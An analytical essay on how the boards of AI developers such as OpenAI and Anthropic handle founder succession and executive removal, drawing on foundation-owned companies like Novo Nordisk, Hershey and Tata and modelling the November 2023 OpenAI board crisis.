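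Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, left for Meta in October 2025. When Barret Zoph left for OpenAI three months later, Murati named Soumith Chintala the new chief technology officer in the same announcement, so staff were not left uncertain about who was in charge.

### Anthropic's provision for its founders leaving

While defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to the company if he controlled it and then died. Musk said that he might pass it on to his children, which Altman called a "hair-raising moment" (Gold and Delouya). Regardless of that dispute, anyone who gives founders lasting control of a company needs to know what will happen to it if they die.

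Anthropic's co-founders hold their voting majority through the Founder LLC. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that, under the company's stock market filing, a 450-day transition begins if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. The company then redeems the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares without payment, and the board then moves to the staggered terms that KSL reported.

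Five of the seven founders would have to leave before the first period started, and the process would take 540 days, which gives the Trust and the directors time to prepare. The founders also can't pass their voting majority to their heirs.

Anthropic's arrangement spreads power among seven people instead of giving it all to the chief executive, as The Straits Times notes in a comparison with SpaceX. But each departure gives the remaining founders more power. Directing the Class F share takes four votes while all seven are members, and only two once three remain. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, were two of the last three, they could together control the general stockholder vote.

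The provision also changes the Trust's position. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If he is also right that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, they would lose that power when Anthropic redeems both classes of stock. Public stockholders would gain the deciding vote on the three board seats the Trust does not fill. The Trust would be most powerful when the company had lost most of the people who built it, so the Trust's habit of leaving trustee seats vacant would matter more.

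Anthropic does not appear to have publicly named a successor who would run the company if its chief executive fell ill or the board dismissed him. Daniela Amodei is the obvious stand-in, because she runs the company's core operations and the technology chief reported to her in late 2025, according to Observer. She could provide continuity during an illness. After a dismissal, however, the directors would be asking her to replace her brother, and she would be both chief executive and chair unless she gave up one role.

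### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have published a succession plan for Altman or named an emergency successor, although the board may have prepared a plan and chosen someone privately. Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI as chief executive. That may be a sincere ambition, but it would not help directors who needed to replace him immediately.

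OpenAI has added experienced deputies since 2023. Fidji Simo, former head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, joined in 2025 to lead its applications business under Altman, and Brockman is still president. But turnover has been high. Murati left in September 2024, less than a year after the crisis. More recently, revenue chief Denise Dresser left, one of several departures before OpenAI's planned share sale, as the Romanian business outlet Capital reported in *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*. At that rate, a list of internal candidates can go out of date within months.

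A stock listing may force OpenAI to disclose more about its succession plans. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish governance guidelines that cover succession, including in an emergency. Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose for its shares, has no equivalent rule.

### A workable plan

An emergency plan should name one person to take over if the chief executive dies or falls ill, and another if the board dismisses him. A loyal deputy is ideal after a death or illness, but after a dismissal may refuse to serve or work for the chief executive's return. Murati might have run OpenAI well if Altman had been in hospital. After a dismissal, an outside chair or a retired executive who already knows the company is a safer choice.

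Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel's *The Use of an Interim CEO During Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (2010) offers some support for appointing the board chair as interim chief executive. Ballinger and Marcel found that companies tended to do worse under interim chief executives, but that this was less of a problem when the interim leader also chaired the board. This is a correlation, and companies that need an interim leader are often already in trouble. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has run a large company and knows OpenAI's staff and investors, but he would have to step back from Sierra, his own company and an OpenAI customer.

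The board should agree beforehand on the terms for any interim leader: how long the appointment lasts, which decisions need the board's consent, and whether the interim leader may seek the permanent job. Rehiring the former chief executive should be one of the decisions that need consent.

For the permanent post, the directors could keep a list of two or three internal candidates and two or three outsiders. They should meet the internal candidates regularly without the chief executive present, and get to know the outsiders well enough to call them at short notice. Once a year the board would review the list, check for new conflicts, and ask what the company would lose if each key person left. The chief executive should give his views and then leave the room.

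The board can test its succession plan by having the chief executive take two weeks off with no contact while the deputy runs the company. American bank regulators encourage a similar absence for staff in sensitive jobs, because someone else doing the work may discover a fraud. At an AI developer, the exercise would show which decisions only the chief executive could make, and might also reveal facts the directors had not heard.

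The board also needs to consider retention terms before a crisis. It could schedule employees' share sales in advance with several buyers, so that one investor loyal to the chief executive cannot easily stop a sale. It could also promise key researchers a payment for staying a year after any change of chief executive, including a planned retirement, so that the promise does not signal that the board has a dismissal in mind. But a rival with enough money can offer them more, and in November 2023 Microsoft was prepared to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

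### Whether naming an heir creates a rival

Chief executives often resist succession planning because a chosen successor can become a competitor. The successor has a reason to exaggerate the chief executive's mistakes, and colleagues may start seeking favor with the person they expect to work for next. The chief executive may respond by withholding information from the successor or forcing them out.

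OpenAI had a version of this problem just below the chief executive. In October 2023, Altman reduced Sutskever's role while another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, was rising in the company. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he included the episode in his memo to the directors. Pachocki resigned in support of Altman that November and became chief scientist when Sutskever left the following year.

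Candidates passed over for chief executive may also leave the company. General Electric made three executives compete to succeed Jack Welch, and when it chose Jeffrey Immelt in 2000, the other two soon left to run Home Depot and 3M. An AI developer could lose such candidates and the researchers who worked for them to its closest rivals.

A controlling board has reason to accept some of this risk. Mobbs's study suggests that a strong internal candidate makes a chief executive's job less secure, which also makes the board's power to dismiss more credible. The directors can limit the rivalry by keeping several candidates and not ranking them in public. They can announce who would take over during an illness, since that threatens nobody. Only the outside directors and the person concerned need to know who would step in after a dismissal.

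## What foundation-owned companies and charitable trusts show

OpenAI and Anthropic have had only a few years to test their controlling boards, but foundations and charitable trusts have controlled other large companies for more than a century. Some have replaced a chief executive or most of a company's directors, and the change lasted. At others, trustees paid themselves too much or bought property from their friends until the state intervened.

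### How foundation ownership works

A Danish entrepreneur near the end of a career can give a controlling stake in the company to an industrial foundation (also called an enterprise foundation), a nonprofit with no owners. The gift is irrevocable. The foundation elects the company's directors, who appoint the managers. The founder picks the first foundation board, which then usually chooses its own successors, though some founders reserved seats for relatives or let an outside body choose. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewer since 1882.

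*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. Their directors receive a fixed fee, averaging about $13,000 a year, and rarely if ever own shares in the company. Shareholders cannot vote them out, and private citizens generally cannot sue them for mismanagement. A state regulator checks that they follow the law and the founder's charter, but it can replace them only for gross violations, not for poor results.

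Germany has similar companies, including Bosch and the optics maker Zeiss. At Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes, while a separate body of trustees holds most of the votes but takes almost none of the profit. Anthropic's Class T share separates money and control in a comparable way. German law also gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff, so a foundation there shares its influence with the workforce. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that German foundation-owned companies employed more labour than similar companies with other owners.

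In the United States, by contrast, Congress in 1969 barred private foundations, which are usually funded by one or a few donors, from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Eldar and Ørberg explain in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that other nonprofits face few such limits, so American law allowed structures like OpenAI's but developed little supervision of them.

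Economists expected foundation-owned companies to do badly because the people in charge don't gain from the company's success or risk much if it fails. These companies are the closest large body of evidence on companies controlled by people with no claim on the profits.

### Managerial distance and performance

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studied why some of these companies did much better than others. They suspected that the difference depended on managerial distance, meaning how separate a foundation's board is, in people and functions, from the board of the company it owns. They introduced the term in an early version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), and later renamed their measure the Foundation Governance Index.

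The 2018 version covers 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. In each of them a foundation held more than half the votes. The index has one point for each feature in the table. The second and third features cannot both apply, so the maximum score is five.

| Feature | A foundation scores a point if | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate boards | No more than two of its directors sit on the company's board | Directors do not have to judge themselves |
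| Private co-owners | Private investors own some of the company | Somebody may complain about poor results |
| Stock market listing | The public can trade some of the shares | The share price gives an outside opinion |
| Several companies | It controls more than one | Directors can compare them |
| Separate offices | Its address differs from the company's | Directors see the company from outside |
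| General charitable purpose | Its charter supports charity in general, not one field or none | Directors want profits to give away |

Companies with separate boards earned 6.4% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% at the others. After controlling for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the index was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average return was 5%.

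Returns were highest where some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. That usually meant one or two people. Companies with no overlap did worse than average, probably because someone has to tell the foundation what is happening inside the company. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, which is far above the range with the highest returns in Denmark.

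The study also found that about 6.5% of the companies changed chief executive in a given year, compared with 17% in a study of American companies. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a change by 1.6, and the effect was stronger where profits were poor. This finding is the most relevant to a controlling board because it suggests that distance makes directors more willing to act. But Hansmann and Thomsen could not distinguish dismissals from retirements.

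Profits might also affect governance. A successful company can more easily list its shares, and its foundation can more easily buy a second company or rent its own office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated the 1998 scores of 84 companies. These scores predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. They also argue that most foundations acquired their structures more or less by chance, from the founder's family circumstances and friendships.

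This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that governance had some effect. A single year's profits are a noisy measure. When the study compared each company only with itself over time, the association disappeared, perhaps because scores hardly changed in five years. No feature had a clear effect when the study tested all six together, so a board cannot tell from the results which one to adopt. Foundations that employed their own chief executive even had less profitable companies, though employing one is a plausible improvement. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such an executive may come to identify with the company and lead the foundation's board to do the same.

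Denmark's savings banks provide a cruder test. A 1988 law let these cooperatives become companies owned by foundations, and it required each bank's board to fill most of the seats on its foundation's board with its own directors, so the banks in effect chose their own supervisors. Only six of the 17 banks that converted survived to 2009, and critics partly blamed the foundations' weak monitoring for the excessive risks some banks had taken. The Danish parliament repealed the requirement in 2011. The overlap between the boards may not have been the only cause, since these foundations also had no admired founder whose wishes the directors felt bound to honour.

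### Survival and long-term ownership

*Industrial foundations as long‐term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Patient ownership suits a mission that may take decades, but it can also keep a poor chief executive in office.

Foundation-owned companies outside Denmark also perform respectably. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies were at least as profitable and as highly valued, and they made better acquisitions. The study also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested and earned more than listed ones. The Danish index,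 however, counts a listing as an advantage, so the research does not clearly show how Anthropic's share sale will affect its governance.

Selection affects all these comparisons. Founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, and foundations seldom sell their companies. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable of Denmark's other companies, which then drop out of the statistics. Several Danish industrial foundations also helped fund Schröder and Thomsen's research. The two researchers conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not that it is inherently superior. In an earlier review of the international evidence, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, Thomsen (2018) warned that good governance in these foundations cannot be taken for granted.

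### Novo Nordisk, 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the shares in the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy but controls the company with more than 70% of the votes. In May 2025 the company dismissed its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, because it was losing its early lead in obesity drugs (Jacobsen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members*). The Foundation then turned its attention to the board that had supervised him.

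The company's directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and otherwise keeping the board together, but the Foundation wanted a much wider change, and the two boards could not agree. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Their departure left only one of the eight directors elected by shareholders, along with four elected by employees. In his statement, Lund cited the Foundation's control of the majority of votes.

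Shareholders elected the replacements 24 days later. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the Foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, also became the company's chair. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would serve two or three years, support the new chief executive, and find a long-term successor as chair. The Foundation had published its reasons and most of its candidates on the day the old directors announced their departure, whereas OpenAI's board had neither ready in November 2023.

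Minority shareholders were less happy. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6% of the company, abstained on Sørensen's election and on his re-election in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping, *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*, 2026). Sørensen now chairs both the Foundation and the company board it supervises. The Danish index would not penalise this, because it allows two shared directors and ignores which seats they hold, but a shared chair matters more than an ordinary shared member. Sørensen gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, the Foundation's investment company, but his successor, Lars Green, also sits on the Foundation's board, according to Novo Holdings.

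The new chair has since recruited directors with more industry experience. For the annual meeting in March 2026, the company nominated Jan van de Winkel, who runs the biotechnology company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, formerly of the drugmaker Takeda. Finance News Network's *Novo Nordisk Boosts Board with Industry Veterans* linked these choices to Sørensen's complaint that the old board had reacted too slowly to problems in the American market. But the Foundation had the votes to replace that board all along, so the complaint also raises doubts about the Foundation's own supervision.

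The executives who lost out are moving to other senior posts in Denmark. Jørgensen is due to become chair of Lundbeck, another Danish drugmaker (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief will run the Lundbeck Foundation, which has a large stake in that company, from January 2027 (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Hansmann and Thomsen wondered whether foundation ownership works in Denmark partly because its business community is small and closely connected. A dismissed executive in such a community has good reason to leave quietly.

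### The Hershey Trust and Pennsylvania's attorney general

State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the law against American charitable trusts, as they are with nonprofits. They can demand records, ask a court to block a transaction or remove trustees, and seek repayment of losses. Most cases settle, partly because a trial would use the charity's own money.

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for children from poor families. The trust has about 80% of the company's votes. In 2002 its directors tried to sell the company, because nearly all the school's wealth depended on one business. The town of Hershey protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trust turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. Most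 of the trust's 17 directors then left in a reorganisation that Fisher had pressed for.

Scholars dispute whether he protected the charity. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that Hershey's shares rose about 25% on news of the planned sale and fell nearly 12% when the trust cancelled it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders, including the trust, about $2.7 billion. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this is one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares beat the market over the surrounding four years.

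The trust could be firm with the chocolate company, and in November 2007 it replaced most of the directors after a period of poor results. But it was careless about its own conduct. In 2006 it had paid about $12 million for a struggling golf course whose investors included the company's chief executive. The attorney general's office investigated, and in 2013 the trust, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to new rules on conflicts of interest, pay and property purchases.

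Three years later the same office accused the trust of breaking that agreement. The 2013 rules had left the same people in charge of enforcing them, but a second settlement changed who was on the board. Several long-serving directors agreed to leave, and the trust accepted a ten-year limit on service, tighter limits on pay, and a duty to notify the attorney general before appointing new directors, which gave the state a chance to object.

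### The Bishop Estate

The Bishop Estate in Hawaii, now Kamehameha Schools, owned about a twelfth of the state's land and was worth billions of dollars. Its purpose was to educate Hawaiian children. Under the founder's will, the justices of the state's Supreme Court chose its five trustees. By the 1990s, the trustees included a former speaker of the state House and a former president of the state Senate. In good years, each trustee earned close to $1 million.

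The trustees both supervised and managed the estate, each taking charge of an area such as education or investments, so nobody was left to check their work. Some of them put their own money into a methane-gas venture that the estate was also investing in, and the estate lost tens of millions of dollars.

The challenge to the trustees began in May 1997, when students, parents and teachers marched against one trustee's interference in how the school was run. That August five respected local figures, including a federal judge, published an essay called *Broken Trust*, and the governor asked the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. The trustees resisted for nearly two years. The state Senate, where they had friends, refused to confirm Bronster for another term. The federal tax authorities then threatened to end the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left, and in May 1999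 judges removed four of them and accepted the fifth's offer to step aside. All five had left permanently by the end of the year.

The Supreme Court justices gave up the role of choosing trustees after the scandal broke. A court now appoints trustees from candidates proposed by a screening committee. They serve limited terms for far lower pay, and a chief executive runs the organisation. The case is a warning about outside nominators, even those who seem ideal for the role. The justices made political appointments to highly paid jobs, and they sat on the court that would hear the estate's appeals.

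### Tata, from 2016 to the present

Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, owns about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company for the Tata group's steel, car and software businesses. On 24 October 2016 the board of Tata Sons removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, although the matter was not on the agenda. He had disagreed with the trusts over strategy and how much he should consult them. Ratan Tata, who chaired the trusts and had led the group for two decades, took over temporarily.

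Like Altman's dismissal, Mistry's was planned in secret and at first not clearly explained. Mistry fought back too, publishing a long letter about the group's losses and going to court. A tribunal ordered his reinstatement in December 2019, but India's Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons in March 2021. By then his successor, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, had been in charge for four years. Mistry's family owned about 18% of Tata Sons, too little to outweigh the trusts' stake, and staff did not walk out en masse.

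In 2022 Tata Sons changed its articles so that nobody could chair both the company and the trusts. Three years later, the Novo Nordisk Foundation allowed one person to chair both the foundation and Novo Nordisk. That arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Ratan Tata's return shows why a controlling body may need one of its own people to step in, but the Tata rule is safer as a permanent arrangement.

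The trustees began to quarrel after Ratan Tata died in October 2024. In September 2025 four of them refused to renew another trustee's seat on the Tata Sons board, reportedly in part because the trusts' representatives on the board were telling them too little. The next month the opposing trustees declined to renew the term of one of the four, Mehli Mistry, and he left. Senior government ministers had by then met the group's leaders about the dispute. Ratan Tata had used his authority to settle disagreements that the trusts' rules did not resolve. After his death, the trusts' 66% stake was of little use while the trustees could not agree on who should represent them.

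### Why some prevailed and others served themselves

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Hershey Trust in 2007 and Tata Trusts all prevailed over executives or directors because their voting power did not depend on the boards they were changing, so nobody could defeat them by persuading a few company directors to resign. They also had someone ready to take charge. Procedure mattered less, since Tata's was poor and the dismissal still held. A fair process probably does more to limit the damage from a conflict than to change who wins.

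The Hershey and Bishop trustees went wrong in decisions about themselves, such as their pay, investments and length of service. No company director or shareholder had the power to stop them. Insiders and the press exposed much of the trouble. The attorneys general intervened late, and their involvement was entangled with politics. Fisher wanted to be governor, and Bronster lost her job. An attorney general is a useful last resort against self-dealing, but is poorly placed to judge whether a trustee has been too timid with a chief executive.

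European reformers want more routine supervision. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, describes a proposed model law that would require at least three directors, disclosure of dealings with related parties, and active oversight of the companies a foundation owns. Three directors is a low minimum, but a clear duty to oversee the company would make it harder for a foundation's board to say it only makes grants.

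### How far the lessons apply to AI developers

The OpenAI Foundation could win a vote as easily as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did and still lose much of the company's value as researchers leave. Much of an AI developer's value lies in what a few hundred researchers know, and competitors will hire them within days. By contrast, employees who leave a brewer cannot take the brewery with them. When the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board, the company had about 78,400 employees, along with factories and patents that no departing executive could take.

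Another difference is the need for outside capital. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, about the same proportion as the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns of Novo Nordisk, and both foundations have voting rights well beyond their shares. But Novo Nordisk funds its growth largely from profits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) also reports that listed companies owned by foundations get bank loans on better terms than those under family or institutional control. Better terms help an established business, but a developer that must keep raising tens of billions of dollars from investors gives them a chance to demand changes each time, regardless of their formal voting rights.

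Most industrial foundations also inherited a working business and a charter that requires them to keep it going. They can judge managers by profits because profits serve the mission. An AI developer's board may have to hold back its best product, and it cannot learn from a share price whether it was right. Some parts of the Danish index could therefore do harm at an AI developer. Outside shareholders and a stock market listing are meant to focus directors on profitability, which a mission-driven developer's board needs to be able to ignore. Separate boards with one or two members in common seem safer to copy.

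Eldar and Ørberg base their account of OpenAI on this difference. They divide nonprofit-controlled companies into those that earn money for a charity, such as Novo Nordisk, and those whose own conduct is supposed to carry out the charity's purpose, such as OpenAI before its restructuring. The main danger for the first kind is that the money never reaches the charity's beneficiaries, and for the second that investors pull the company away from its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg would regulate the second kind more strictly, and they care more about independence from investors than from founders or donors. In their view, the 2025 restructuring appears to move OpenAI towards the first kind, since it removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit a large stake to fund good causes.

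If they are right, the Danish evidence on profits becomes more relevant to OpenAI, but the Foundation could then succeed as a grant-maker while failing to make AI safer. Their focus on investors is also too narrow, because a rule that kept only outside investors at a distance would not have restrained the founder and staff who helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023.

The law professor Darryll Jones, in *Enterprise Foundations*, notes that attorneys general could in theory enforce OpenAI's public purpose. The Hershey and Bishop cases suggest that they would more readily challenge a suspicious contract than a decision to release a model. The October 2025 settlement at least gives attorneys general written commitments to enforce.

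Fortune (2026) describes a less sympathetic argument from an academic paper about "guardians", people appointed to protect a company's mission. According to the paper, OpenAI's directors hurt both investors and their own cause, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left. Its author told Fortune that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety". Those people did leave, but the conclusion assumes they would have kept their influence if the board had done nothing, even though Altman was already discussing Toner's removal before the directors acted. The older cases suggest a narrower criticism. The controlling bodies that won had secured both the votes and a replacement before they acted, while OpenAI's directors had secured only the votes.

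## Whether a better-designed board could have held in November 2023

Employees, investors and Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but they forced the directors to take Altman back. Their only leverage was the threat to withdraw what the company needed from them. A better board would have had to prevent enough of those threats or be willing to accept the consequences.

### The pressures and when they began

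When the directors acted, the investment firm Thrive Capital was already leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early in 2023. Altman's removal put the sale at risk, so employees stood to lose money from Friday afternoon, before anyone asked them to sign a letter supporting him.

By Saturday morning, some employees also had a possible alternative to OpenAI. Brockman told the podcast publisher Farnam Street about a backup company called "Phoenix", designed at Altman's house that morning. Microsoft made a stronger offer on Monday 20 November. It offered Altman and Brockman a new team and, according to the staff letter, assured every OpenAI employee of a job. About 97% of the staff signed the letter. On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay.

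OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for its computing power. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and sold OpenAI computing at sharp discounts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. According to press reports that weekend, much of the latest investment was in computing credits, which Microsoft had not yet fully provided. Nadella said on Monday that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to the technology to carry on without OpenAI.

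Nadella rejected suggestions that Microsoft had pressured the board to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, but Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026) reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return. He also testified that he was "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse". He may have offered the jobs mainly to stop researchers from scattering to competitors, but the offer made it much easier for them to leave.

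Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend and reportedly drew up a list of possible new directors, including Taylor. On Monday Reuters reported that some were taking legal advice about suing the board. Their case looked weak because they had signed terms that put the mission above profit, but a lawsuit could still have taken years to defend.

The directors also came under personal pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported Toner's claim that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. By her account, he argued that the directors would breach their duties if they refused to resign and the company fell apart. That argument was legally doubtful for a charity, but she had to respond to it during a crisis that had made her internationally known.

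### The removal as a bargain

Each side's strength in a negotiation depends on what it would have left if the talks failed. The directors could legally refuse to reinstate Altman for as long as they liked. But they would keep refusing only if they would rather have the company that remained after staff and partners left than accept the best terms they could negotiate for his return.

A simple example shows how the choice changed over the weekend. Suppose the directors score each outcome by what it does for the mission, with 100 for an intact company under a chief executive they trust. A company without most of its staff scores *D*, a negotiated return scores *R*, and the chance that most of the staff leave is *q*. The directors should hold out only if:

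*q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × 100 > *R*

Let *D* be 10 and *R* be 40. The depleted company scores low because its researchers would still be building powerful AI, but at Microsoft, which has no charitable mission. If there is a 50% chance that the staff leave, holding out is worth 55, which is more than the 40 from settling, so the directors should hold out. If the chance is 90%, holding out is worth 19 and they should settle. The two options are equal when the chance is about 67%.

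On Friday evening, when three senior researchers had resigned, a director could reasonably have put the chance below 67%. That estimate was much harder to defend on Monday, after nearly everyone had signed the letter. Some signatories were probably bluffing, since signing alongside 700 colleagues carried little risk. Toner said in May 2024 that people had told staff there were only two possibilities, Altman's return with a board he controlled or the destruction of OpenAI. The eventual settlement led to neither of these outcomes.

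The values a director assigns to the outcomes matter as much as the odds. A director who scored a smaller, slower OpenAI at 50 would hold out even if every employee was certain to leave. Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission suggests that her view was closer to this one. Daily Tribune reported that Sutskever, by contrast, came to fear that the removal could destroy the company.

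Altman's side would also have given up a lot by moving to Microsoft, including OpenAI's name, its products and perhaps much of the value of the staff's shares. Suppose Altman and his allies valued a return on their own terms at 100 and a move to Microsoft at 50. They would then have accepted any return worth more than 50 to them, so the directors would have had room to demand concessions.

The directors did obtain some concessions. Altman had insisted that everyone who voted to remove him leave the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman gave up their own seats, the two new directors came from outside the company, and Altman accepted an inquiry. The directors did not get him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. When they pressed him to do so on a call after his removal, he replied, "I can't change my personality," according to the New Yorker reporting quoted by thezvi.

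Most of these gains were short-lived. Altman was back on the board within four months, and Toner and McCauley complained, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had kept the inquiry's report secret. Before they resigned and lost their bargaining power, the departing directors could have asked for a published report and a two-year bar on Altman's return to the board, both enforceable by someone outside the company.

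### The five days with each reform

On a board with nine filled seats and an outside chair, five willing outsiders could have removed Altman without Sutskever's vote. Sutskever's apology on Monday left the board's majority intact, but it showed employees that the directors were divided. A larger board would have made his change of mind less important, though it would also have given Altman's allies more directors to approach.

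An outside appointer would have mattered most on Monday, when the staff demanded that the directors resign. If the directors had resigned, the appointer would have chosen their replacements, and Altman's allies would have had to press the new board for his return. The new board would have faced the same choice between running a depleted company and negotiating that return, so the reform would mainly have delayed the decision.

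A formal inquiry would have brought the confrontation forward to early November, when Altman would have gone on leave. Employees might have been less willing to walk out over a 30-day suspension that ended with a hearing. But Altman's allies needed only a morning to plan Phoenix, and a month's leave would have given Microsoft plenty of time to prepare an offer.

Better information and technical staff would have given the directors stronger evidence, but they would still have needed a prepared explanation to convey it to the people threatening to leave. According to The Indian Express, Nadella testified that the directors could have told him "what are the incidents". If they had done so on Friday, he might have spent the weekend helping the interim chief executive, or he might have decided that an undisclosed fund and a product launch were not worth losing the staff over.

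A prepared successor would probably have helped more than any other reform. The board would not have lost its first appointee over the weekend or introduced the staff to a stranger on Sunday night. Nadella said his priority was continuity for Microsoft's customers, and a capable interim leader could have promised him that on the first day.

The table shows how each reform would have changed each pressure. Every row except the last shows the effect of adopting one reform alone.

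| Reform | Staff leaving | Microsoft's job offers | Share sale | One computing supplier | Threats to sue | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board, outside chair | Reduced: Sutskever matters less | Untouched: Microsoft can still hire | Untouched: sale still at risk | Untouched: same supplier | Reduced: more disinterested votes | Reduced: more people share the blame |
| Outside appointer | Untouched: staff can still go | Untouched: same offer | Untouched: sale still at risk | Untouched: same supplier | Untouched: same defendants | Reduced: less to gain by forcing directors out |
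| Independent directors with fees, insurance and lawyers | Untouched: staff still want Altman | Untouched: same offer | Untouched: sale still at risk | Untouched: same supplier | Removed as a financial risk, if insurance outlasts the company | Reduced: bad publicity remains |
| Safety committee with staff and information | Untouched: evidence helps only once shared | Untouched: same offer | Untouched: sale still at risk | Untouched: same supplier | Reduced: directors are better informed | Reduced: directors are surer of their case |
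| Inquiry before dismissal | Reduced: meets the complaint about process | Untouched: more time to prepare an offer | Untouched: buyers may withdraw | Untouched: same supplier | Reduced: a record of care | Reduced: outside findings support directors |
| Prepared explanation | Reduced: staff hear examples | Reduced: Nadella gets an answer | Untouched: price depends on staff staying | Untouched: same supplier | Untouched: detail brings a defamation risk | Reduced: one spokesperson takes questions |
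| Successor ready | Reduced: staff know who leads | Reduced: customers see continuity | Reduced: buyers can judge the new leader | Untouched: same supplier | Reduced: smaller losses to claim | Reduced: a shorter crisis |
| All together | Reduced: better case and leader, same loyalty | Reduced: less reason to offer, same ability | Reduced: buyers may still withdraw | Untouched: same supplier | Removed, on the same condition | Reduced: directors remain public targets |

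Even together, these reforms would not have given OpenAI a second supplier, and only a ready successor would have done much to save the share sale. The reforms would otherwise have helped by making employees less likely to leave and directors better able to withstand the pressure.

In the example, suppose all the reforms together raise the value of the depleted company from 10 to 20, because a capable leader is in place to rebuild it. The directors should then hold out if the chance of an exodus is below 75%. The reforms would have needed to reduce that chance from 90% to below 75%, which is plausible but far from certain. Even at 90%, holding out is now worth 28 instead of 19, so the board could have refused any settlement worth less than 28. A reformed board would probably have won a better settlement, and might have kept Altman out.

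### Bad execution or an impossible task

Few people left at first, which is the best evidence that the directors simply handled the removal badly. The staff letter came after three days in which the directors explained almost nothing and appointed two new chief executives. They had deliberated for weeks without a leak, so they had time to prepare a statement and a successor. The foundations and trusts that prevailed elsewhere had a replacement ready when they acted. On this view, a competent board with the same legal powers would have prevailed too.

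Better execution would have improved the board's chances, but it would not have changed what most of the staff stood to lose. Employees already had a financial interest in Altman's return before the board made its first mistake. His allies were also planning a rival company within a day, before the board's silence could have done much damage.

Toner and McCauley drew a more pessimistic lesson in The Economist in May 2024. They argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments need to regulate AI companies. They thought that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, whose founders had designed it for that purpose.

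Their argument is strongest on the sources of the pressure, which were not mistakes. OpenAI paid staff in equity because rivals did, and took Microsoft's money because training large models costs billions of dollars. Any developer that wants to build the most capable models needs researchers and computing power, and those who supply them can threaten to stop. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three, despite their different legal structures, resolve any tension in favour of financial interest.

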